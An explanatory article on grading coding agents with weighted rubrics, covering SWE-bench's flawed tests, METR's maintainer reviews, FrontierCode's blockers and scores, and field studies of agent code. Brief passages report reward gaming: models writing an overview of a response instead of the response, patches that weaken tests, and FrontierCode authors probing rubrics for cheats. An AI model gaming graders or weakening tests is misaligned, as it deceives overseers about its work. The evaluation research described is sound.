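# Rubric-based grading of code quality and of software engineering agents' runs

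## What is a rubric for code, and how does it produce a score?

A rubric for code is a written list of criteria, usually weighted. A language model checks a piece of programming work against the criteria and combines the results into a single score. Researchers use such rubrics mainly to grade coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to change software with little human help. The older method is to run tests on the agent's code to see whether it does the right thing on the inputs the tests cover. Tests show much less about whether another programmer could read the code, or whether the agent rewrote large parts of the code that it wasn't asked to change. Rubrics are an attempt to measure these qualities. The method is new, and most of the evidence dates from 2026.

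### Agents, patches and tests

A coding agent starts from a written task and a copy of a repository, the files that make up a software project. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 133 studies, describes agents that plan, search the code, edit files, run tests, read the logs and revise their approach. The end product is a patch (also called a diff), the set of line changes the agent proposes. A patch submitted for review is a pull request, and a maintainer, a person responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main codebase. The run also produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and edits, with the results it saw. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that trajectories often run past 100 turns.

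A unit test is a short program that runs one part of the code on a known input and checks the result. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses such tests to grade agents on 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories. Each task pairs an issue, typically a bug report or feature request, with the merged pull request that dealt with it. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The benchmark software then applies the agent's patch and runs the task's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others per task check whether existing behaviour still works. The patch resolves the task only if they all pass.

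In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Scores have since risen so much that researchers now audit the tests as well as the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers move from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 tasks, to a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Pass rates on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of Pro tasks are broken and retracted the recommendation. Rubric researchers still use Verified because public submissions to it supply thousands of patches with known test results.

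### From criteria to a score

The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a marking guide. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models and set four requirements: the criteria must be written in explicit natural language, be clearly structured, be divided into independent units, and allow a separate, repeatable check of each one. A model grader, which papers often call an LLM judge, is a language model that receives the work and the rubric and does the checking.

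Each criterion states one property, and in most code rubrics the grader marks it as met or not met. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, supports yes-or-no criteria, ordered scales and unordered categories. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, its grader matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion and 38–58% of the time on the four ordered scales, though on the scales it was usually within one step of the reference. Because only one criterion was yes-or-no, this result only suggests that such criteria are easier to grade accurately.

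Write $s_i$ for the mark on criterion $i$ (1 if met, 0 if not) and $w_i$ for its weight. The score is the share of the total weight that the patch earns:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, with weights of 1 for nice-to-have criteria, 2 for important ones and 3 for must-haves. They hide the weights from the grader so that the weights cannot influence its marks.

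Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that reads structured text. The table shows a rubric with four criteria and the marks for three imaginary patches.

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the reported behaviour | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps the public interface | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edits only the parser module | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
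| Does not weaken tests | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | 10 | **0.8** | **0.7** | **0.6** |
| **Score if the first criterion is a blocker** | | **0.8** | **0** | **0.6** |

Patch A fixes the bug but also changes code outside the parser, so it earns 8 of 10 points, a score of 0.8. Patch B doesn't fix the bug but still scores 0.7, because the other three criteria only require that a patch do no harm. An empty patch would also score 0.7. Patch C fixes the bug messily and scores lower than Patch B.

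The usual solution is to make the first criterion a blocker, so a patch that fails it scores zero regardless of its other marks. Lu, Pan and colleagues use blockers in FrontierCode, a benchmark they built with open-source maintainers (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Raising the criterion's weight is a poor substitute. To push patch B below 0.5, the fix would need a weight above 7, more than the other three criteria together, and patch A would then lose less than 0.15 for straying outside the parser. But a blocker also makes a single grading error very damaging. If the grader wrongly decides that patch A leaves the bug in place, the plain formula lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.5, while the blocker lowers it to 0.

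There are other ways to turn marks into a score. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights for faults and divide the total by the sum of the positive weights. If the fourth criterion becomes "weakens tests" with a weight of −2, a patch that weakens a test but meets every other criterion scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75, compared with 0.8 under the table's rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tried having the grader read all the criteria and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. In their medical and scientific experiments, this did better overall than a fixed weighted sum, which they found could be brittle, although the sum is easier to inspect. They also point out that passing a test is a rubric with one criterion, so the SWE-bench verdict is a special case of the formula.

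Gerek and colleagues interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the requirements sampled for the task, weighted by importance. The score is not the probability that the patch passes the tests or the percentage of the work completed. Another rubric for the same task would sample somewhat different requirements, so they compare raw scores only between patches graded against the same rubric.

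### Three uses, and a measure of good ordering

Researchers can compare agents by averaging each agent's scores over many tasks. They can also use the score for best-of-K selection, in which an agent produces K patches for one task and a grader keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score can serve as the reward, the number a model is trained to increase.

These uses require different things of the score. For selection, it only has to rank the patches for one task correctly, which the plain rubric above would fail to do if the choice were between B and C. As a training reward, it has to stay reliable while a model searches for whatever raises it, which is much harder.

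The common measure of ordering is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good patch scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ordering is 1. Take A and C as the good patches, and B as a bad one along with a patch D that keeps the interface and fails everything else:

- Good patches score 0.8 and 0.6; bad patches score 0.7 and 0.3.
- Three of the four good–bad pairs are in the right order (only C against B is wrong), so AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75.

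With the blocker in place, the scores of both bad patches drop to zero and AUROC rises to 1. AUROC doesn't measure the size of the gap between good and bad patches, so good patches at 0.51 and bad ones at 0.50 would also give a 1.

Gerek and colleagues count a patch as "good" if it passed the designated tests. They compute AUROC separately within each task and average the results. Their data show the weakness of patch B's rubric on real code. A patch can avoid every kind of collateral damage, such as weakened tests or needless changes to dependencies, without fixing anything, and criteria about such damage reached only 0.583 when scored alone. Criteria about whether the patch does what the issue requests reached 0.766.

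The AUROC depends on how "good" is defined. If a good patch is one that passes the tests, the AUROC measures how well the rubric agrees with the tests, so it cannot show whether the rubric catches what the tests miss. Someone has to look at the patches to find that out.

### Choices in the design

Systems that use the same formula can differ in most other ways, including who writes the criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Gerek and colleagues instead have a model write each rubric, at a median cost of 25 cents. At Google, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, have a model draft a rubric for each bug and developers correct it. The developers revised 44 of 50 drafts, which suggests that the drafts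 usually needed correction.

A rubric can also be general or specific to one task. "The code is readable" applies to any patch, while "edits only the parser module" suits a particular task. Gunjal and colleagues trained models using both kinds of rubric, outside programming, and the fixed general list did worse because it missed what each prompt required. To write specific criteria for code, the writer needs to have seen the repository. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a criterion that only requires the patch to touch the right code path with one that leaves the grader far less to guess, because it names the file, the interface to preserve and the edge case to handle.

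Most code rubrics apply to the patch, but some apply to the trajectory. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) splits records of agents working with people into segments and rates the agent's behaviour in each. Graders cannot tell from the patch alone that an agent reached a correct answer by a bad method. The patch also doesn't help when the right output is no code at all, a case that *sudo L7* (2026) raises. However, one reason to leave the trajectory out is that an agent's written reasoning can unduly influence the grader. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) withheld it for this reason in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*.

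The grader may see one candidate at a time, two together, or more than two. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of model graders in software engineering, calls these point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise evaluation. Earlier work that Gerek and colleagues cite found that graders comparing two patches can change their verdict when the order of the patches is swapped, while graders scoring patches one by one often produce ties. Comparing candidates also gives only a ranking within the group, which is enough for choosing one but awkward for a benchmark.

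The grader may or may not have access to the repository, regardless of whether the rubric's writer did. In Gerek and colleagues' system, the writer explores the code, but the grader sees only the issue, the patch and the criteria, in a single model call with a median cost of half a cent. If the patch changes a function that some untouched file still calls in the old way, the grader can't check that file. Dong and colleagues give their grader the repository, the trajectories and the test results, and let it run its own checks. Grading one group of attempts takes about 600 seconds on average.

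### Where the method came from

Until 2025, people used rubrics for language models mostly to evaluate answers. That July, Gunjal and colleagues used them as training rewards in medicine and science, where no test can settle whether an answer is good. On HealthBench, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a reward based on direct 1-to-10 ratings. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied a similar idea to general instructions, using objective criteria that each covered one aspect. It also reported that in initial experiments, models sometimes learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

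Shi and colleagues extended the approach to bug fixes in November 2025 because human reviewers disagreed about which patches were valid. Three of the researchers independently judged 52 patches for five bugs, each using their own rubric, and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Three newcomers who shared one carefully written rubric per bug reached 0.66. The study is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between reviewers came from different ideas of what a valid fix requires.

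Work on whole repositories followed in 2026. In Agentic Rubrics, an agent explored the codebase before writing the criteria. That paper shares three authors, including Gunjal, with the 2025 rewards paper. FrontierCode's expert-written rubrics came out in June. By September, Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi were using a grader's rankings of code quality to help train models with up to 1.02 trillion parameters.

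## Why do passing tests not settle whether code is good?

A project may refuse a patch that passes every test for its task. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers to review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Tests also fail some good patches.

### What maintainers made of patches that passed

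METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the agents' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on all 500. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed them and served as a side check. The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, all dating from mid-2024 to late 2025.

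The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, in private copies of each repository as it stood at the time of the issue. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. The maintainers did not have continuous integration, the service that normally runs a project's tests and style checks on every pull request, so METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. METR also gave the agents some leeway by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to hold missing tests against a patch.

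Reviewers are fallible too, so METR mixed in 47 reference patches, the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them. METR treats this rate as the benchmark for a good patch and divides each model's merge rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

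On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points above their adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If $T$ is the average test score and $M$ the average raw merge rate, then

$$T - M = 34.9 \quad\text{and}\quad T - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives $M \approx 23$ and $T \approx 58$.

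| | Reference patches | Agents' patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 100% | about 58% |
| Maintainers accept | 68% | about 23% |
| Maintainers accept, adjusted | 100% | about 33% |

The merge rates in the table count any agent patch that failed the tests as rejected. The maintainers accepted about four in ten of the agent patches that passed, compared with about seven in ten of the human patches.

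METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Others solved the issue but broke unrelated code. A third group failed on core functionality, because they had bugs or didn't fix the reported problem. This last group is the most serious failure of the tests, which are supposed to check that code behaves correctly. A rubric that covered only style would therefore leave out some of the faults that tests miss.

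The reasons maintainers rejected patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches also failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet. It improved mostly by producing more patches that passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. METR recorded only the main reason for each rejection, and a patch rejected as broken may also have been badly written, so these counts probably understate how common poor quality was.

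The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the results can't show whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's. The evidence that the gap was growing is weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

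METR does not claim that these results show a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The study used one benchmark and one harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. The tasks were small, with reference patches averaging about 17 changed lines. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24.2 points may not hold for later ones. The study shows that, at least for these models, a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified didn't mean that an agent could resolve 60% of issues to a maintainer's satisfaction.

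### The human standard is noisy

The 68% acceptance rate for reference patches matters as much as the gap, because all 47 patches had once been accepted, yet maintainers of the same projects now refused about 15 of them. Some of the refusals may be due to the artificial setting, since the issues were old and the maintainers had no continuous integration. Much of the rest seems to be disagreement about finishing touches. The maintainers judged the average reference patch to be about 90% of the way to something they would merge, and they put around 85% of the reference patches at 80% or further.

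METR repeated the comparison with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The agents' adjusted scores were again roughly half of their test scores, so fussiness over finishing touches does not explain the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments.

Noise in reviewers' verdicts limits how closely any grader can agree with them. Even if all 47 reference patches are acceptable, a grader that passed every one would agree with METR's maintainers only 68% of the time. When two competent reviewers disagree about a patch, any verdict contradicts one of them. A model grader's rate of agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same patches. METR's 68% is only a rough estimate of that human agreement rate, because it compares a maintainer's verdict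 today with a project's past decision.

The 68% baseline is also imprecise. It comes from 47 patches, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A baseline of 54% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 80% would widen it to about 29. There is a gap either way, but the standard error of 2.7 greatly understates the uncertainty in its size.

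Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers refuse good agent patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the true share of mergeable agent patches is below 33%. On the other hand, some maintainers may have accepted reference patches more readily because they recognised them as ones their own project had merged. That would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse than they were.

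### Tests that fail good patches

METR assumes that maintainers would refuse any patch that fails the tests. It checked this with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid patch had failed. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results.

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, published two weeks earlier, found many more faulty tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced software engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring particular implementation details and so failing correct patches that lacked them. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other problems.

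One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem but gives its function a different name, the test file crashes on import before checking any behaviour. A wide case comes from the mathematics library sympy, where the original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function. The task describes only one of the three, but the tests cover them all, and OpenAI's models often fixed the one described and failed on the other two.

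OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and tasks with impossible tests are especially likely to be in that group, so the 59.4% does not apply to the benchmark as a whole. The figure corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500 if all the unaudited tasks are sound. Even that is higher than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated for flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. METR's single case in 27 can't settle the rate, because a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 1% to 18%, and METR did not choose it at random.

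Tests with hidden requirements also favour models that have already seen the answer, so passing them can reflect memory as well as skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed three models from different companies and got each to reproduce reference patches or details of the task text for some tasks.

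SWE-bench Pro had similar faults. In a later audit, OpenAI used an automated filter to screen all 731 public tasks, and it flagged 286 as suspicious. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final call, which resulted in 200 being judged broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% comes from these two results. It describes the benchmark much better than the 59.4% figure describes Verified because the filter screened every public task, but it excludes any broken tasks the filter missed.

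Besides overly strict tests, the reviewers found tests in Pro with such low coverage that an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, low coverage was the problem the engineers chose most often, while the agent-led review put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI says the strict tests are too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change and did not need to allow for every other valid solution. A rubric can also be too strict if its writer turns incidental details of the reference patch into criteria.

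Wrongly failed patches and wrongly passed ones partly cancel out in a benchmark's overall score, but that doesn't help best-of-K selection or training, which both depend on judging individual patches correctly.

### Agents' code in working projects

Benchmark reviews concern old issues and hypothetical merges. Some evidence from live projects supports the same conclusion, though other factors could explain part of it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests in popular open-source projects to see whether someone soon had to repair them. They came from five coding agents and dated from December 2024 to July 2025. The study compared them with 5,044 merged human pull requests from the same period.

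They first looked for later pull requests, merged within 30 days, that carried a "fix" label and changed at least one of the same files. Two changes can touch the same file for unrelated reasons, so they then used a language model to check whether each later change repaired the earlier one. A human annotator reviewed samples of the model's classifications and found that 90% of the fixes it had identified were genuine, for both agent and human code.

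Over the period that both groups shared, 3.68% of agent merges needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of human merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is small, about 13 extra fixes per thousand merges, and is based on 74 agent merges and 95 human ones. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or type of the change, and agents may have received different work. Lighter review before merging may also contribute. Earlier research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found no recorded human review on 61.4% of agent pull requests.

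Most merges needed no fix in the 30 days, but that doesn't make them good code. The method misses repairs that came later or in other files, and hard-to-read code may never prompt a pull request labelled as a fix. When the researchers pooled all the projects, review time, number of commits and similar records looked nearly the same for agent merges that needed fixing and those that didn't. Within a single repository, however, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that the useful signal may lie in the code itself, and point to an earlier model that read the code changes and predicted later modification with an AUROC of 0.671, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

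Company data show that weak drafts also do harm earlier, during review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton of Harvard studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' activity. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the researchers compared changes at early adopters with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. After adoption, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Completed work, measured by the tasks and projects teams closed in their tracking software, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

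Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to a bottleneck in code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the working paper, gives the detailed figures. The share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, rising by 0.12 from a baseline of 0.13. Average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so worse drafts are a natural explanation for these increases.

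But the study is observational. It assumes that early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, and its averages cover whole firms, including code that people wrote without an agent. Reviewers may also have become stricter. Pipeline Mag reports that one engineer interviewed for the paper described a new rule requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, introduced after such code caused outages. These numbers come from the August 2026 version. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the researchers updated the paper in November with 655 firms and data up to August 2026.

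*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, the reverse of the pattern in the firms. The same shift appeared in a comparison group of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. A project's willingness to merge can therefore change for reasons unrelated to a patch's quality, which adds further noise to any score that uses merge decisions as the standard.

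## How do experts write rubrics, and what do they find?

Tests fail some good patches and pass some bad ones, so two companies have paid experienced programmers to write down what they would look for in a review. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026. Project maintainers wrote its rubrics, which describe what a patch needs before a project would merge it. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE Atlas a month earlier. It covers work that bug-fixing benchmarks leave out, such as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

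### What FrontierCode checks

The first version of FrontierCode has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The maintainers took some tasks from chains of related pull requests and others from freeform requests, whereas SWE-bench builds each task from a single pull request. The agent gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's general rules on testing and style. Lu and colleagues kept the descriptions short because they expect the agent to work out what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would.

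The rubrics cover six axes.

| Axis | How FrontierCode checks it | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Runs hidden tests on the patched code | A program, sometimes after a model has adapted the tests |
| Regression safety | Runs a command to see whether existing behaviour still works | A program |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Runs the project's build, lint and style checks | A program |
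| Test correctness | Runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail | A program |
| Scope | Compares the patch with limits on files and size | A program, sometimes with a model |
| Code quality | Compares the patch with a written instruction | A model grader |

(A lint check scans code for style errors and likely mistakes.) Only the code quality score depends entirely on a model's judgment. Lu and colleagues use a program wherever one can decide the answer, and reserve the model grader for qualities such as readability and fit with the project's architecture. An unreliable model grader would therefore do less harm here than in a rubric where a model grades every item.

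Programmers usually submit tests along with a fix, and a test that passes whatever the code does is worthless. The test-correctness check therefore runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code. If they pass, they don't detect the bug. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but an agent can satisfy it by accident. For example, if the fix adds a new function and the test calls it, the test fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test checks nothing about what the function does.

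FrontierCode also addresses tests that are too narrow, like the pylint test that only worked with a function named `get_annotation`. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, so that names and error wording match the agent's choices. The tests then run as usual, and an agent that had named its function `read_type_hint` would no longer fail for that reason. The drawback is that the one part of the grading that used to be mechanical now depends partly on a model. If the model edits too freely, it could repair a real fault in the patch or loosen a check that the patch should have failed.

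In FrontierCode, the maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers include correctness, as well as limits on speed or scope if the maintainer would refuse a patch that broke them. Non-blockers typically include style, type safety and readability. Alongside the score, FrontierCode reports a pass rate, the share of patches that satisfy every blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero and a passing patch scores at most 1, so a model's pass rate can't be lower than its score. If a model scores 45%, at most 55% of its patches failed a blocker, and possibly somewhat fewer.

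### Testing the rubric before using it

Lu and colleagues found rubrics harder to debug than tests. A test sorts patches into two groups, and its author can look for patches in the wrong group. Two working patches can get different marks on every criterion of a rubric, so the author has to compare several patches and see whether the better ones score higher. Each FrontierCode task goes through these steps:

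1. The author goes through the rubric item by item and writes down the reason for each criterion.
2. The author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin also looks for ways to cheat.
3. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.
4. The author writes four different solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric can tell them apart.
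5. An experienced lead reviews the task over several rounds, and then a Cognition researcher reviews it with the lead and the author. For a random subset, researchers solve the task themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading fair.

Reviewers can send a task back at any stage, and most tasks go round more than once.

The second step would have caught the parser rubric that gave 0.7 to an empty patch. The third directly tests for over-specified criteria by producing an alternative correct patch and checking whether the rubric rejects it. But the author has to think of that alternative after spending days on one solution, and agents may find valid approaches the author never considered.

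All five steps also take the author's idea of a good patch as the standard, with some correction from the reviewers. Lu and colleagues write that a pull request meeting the criteria would get approval, but they don't report testing this by having maintainers review agents' patches without seeing the scores. METR's maintainers refused about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so a second maintainer might well have listed different blockers.

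### A blocker that working code fails

One published task, from the C++ project jsonschema, shows how demanding the blockers can be. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error, the channel programs use for messages rather than results.

The difficulty is that some warnings run over several lines. Calling the function once per line would repeat the prefix. The maintainer's rubric has a blocker requiring the whole message to go through a single call, as in this simplified version:

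```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the others straight to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so no test of the program's output can distinguish them, and the grader has to read the code. The difference would matter if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, because the first line of each long warning would go to the file while the rest would still appear on the screen.

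There is a good case for the criterion. The task asks the agent to "encapsulate all warning logs", and the point of encapsulation is that the rest of the code no longer has to specify where warnings go. Opus's version still specifies this at every long warning. The criterion also seems to allow more than one implementation, since an agent could instead join the lines into a single string and pass it to the function once.

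Making the criterion a blocker is harder to defend. The task description also states that warnings always go to standard error, so an agent could reasonably treat the destination as permanent. A human reviewer would probably leave a comment, and the contributor would fix the problem in minutes. As a blocker, the criterion gives a patch that does nearly all of the work the same zero as a patch that does none. If it were a non-blocker with a tenth of the total weight, Opus's patch could still score 0.9.

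The zero makes sense as a measure of whether the maintainer would merge this patch as it stands, but it would mislead anyone who reads it as the share of the job that the agent can do.

### FrontierCode's scores, from version 1.0 to 2.0

At launch, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times on each task at every available level of reasoning effort and reported results from the best level. They gave results for three nested sets: all 150 tasks (Extended), the hardest 100 (Main) and the hardest 50 (Diamond). Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4%. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with 37%, 16% and 3.8%.

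Because the sets are nested, subtraction gives the scores on tasks that are in a larger set but not in a smaller one. For example, Opus scored about 2 × 34.3 − 13.4 = 55.2% on the 50 tasks that are in Main but not in Diamond.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% |

The derived figures are approximate, because a model's best effort level may differ from set to set. On the easiest third, the open model was nearly as good as the leader, even when every maintainer's blockers applied. The low headline figures therefore come from a hard subset of tasks, and don't mean that agents' code is generally unfit to merge. If Cognition chose the hardest tasks by where models failed, that selection also partly explains the low Diamond scores.

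Cognition later released version 1.1. According to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version distinguishes legitimate internet use from looking up sources that contain the solution, and gives a zero to any run flagged for unfair use. The tasks come from public projects, so an agent with web access might otherwise find the merged fix. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the Main set, about 20 points above Opus 4.8's 34.3%, but the earlier score came from version 1.0, a slightly different benchmark.

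The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), dates from 27 October 2026. It describes tasks from 55% more repositories than version 1.1, with 43% more blockers. The tasks include security patches and performance work. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. The table gives the scores Cognition published side by side; the 1.1 figures are for the Main set.

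| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

On version 1.1, less than 11 points separated the top model from the bottom one. With only 100 tasks, the standard error of a single score could be as high as 5 points, so much of that ranking was uncertain. Grok, Gemini and Muse were effectively tied. On version 2.0, the range is almost 28 points, and the top two models are far ahead of the rest. Cognition changed the tasks, their size and the number of blockers at the same time, so it's unclear which change widened the range.

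Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used the company's own benchmark to advertise its model SWE-2 as within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 64% cheaper. Six weeks later, SWE-2 fell from third place in the table to sixth. The likelier explanation is that version 1.1 of the benchmark had become too easy to show the distance between SWE-2 and the leaders, rather than that Cognition had tuned the model to the old tasks. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2 beat K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gain from training carried over to the new tasks. SWE-2 was also well behind on an outside benchmark before version 2.0 came out, scoring 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4 against 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Even so, a company that ranks its own product should expect outsiders to want to check the results, and they can't because the tasks are private.

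Version 2.0 also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. These criteria require things the task description never mentions but which the agent could infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same fault, the agent should fix both. Such criteria are uncomfortably close to the overly wide tests that OpenAI counted against SWE-bench Verified, such as the sympy one. One can defend them by arguing that a careful programmer could find the sibling bug by reading the code, but whether that is true has to be judged for each task and depends on what the maintainer considers obvious. Thoroughness also conflicts with the scope checks, since fixing the sibling bug means editing code the bug report doesn't mention.

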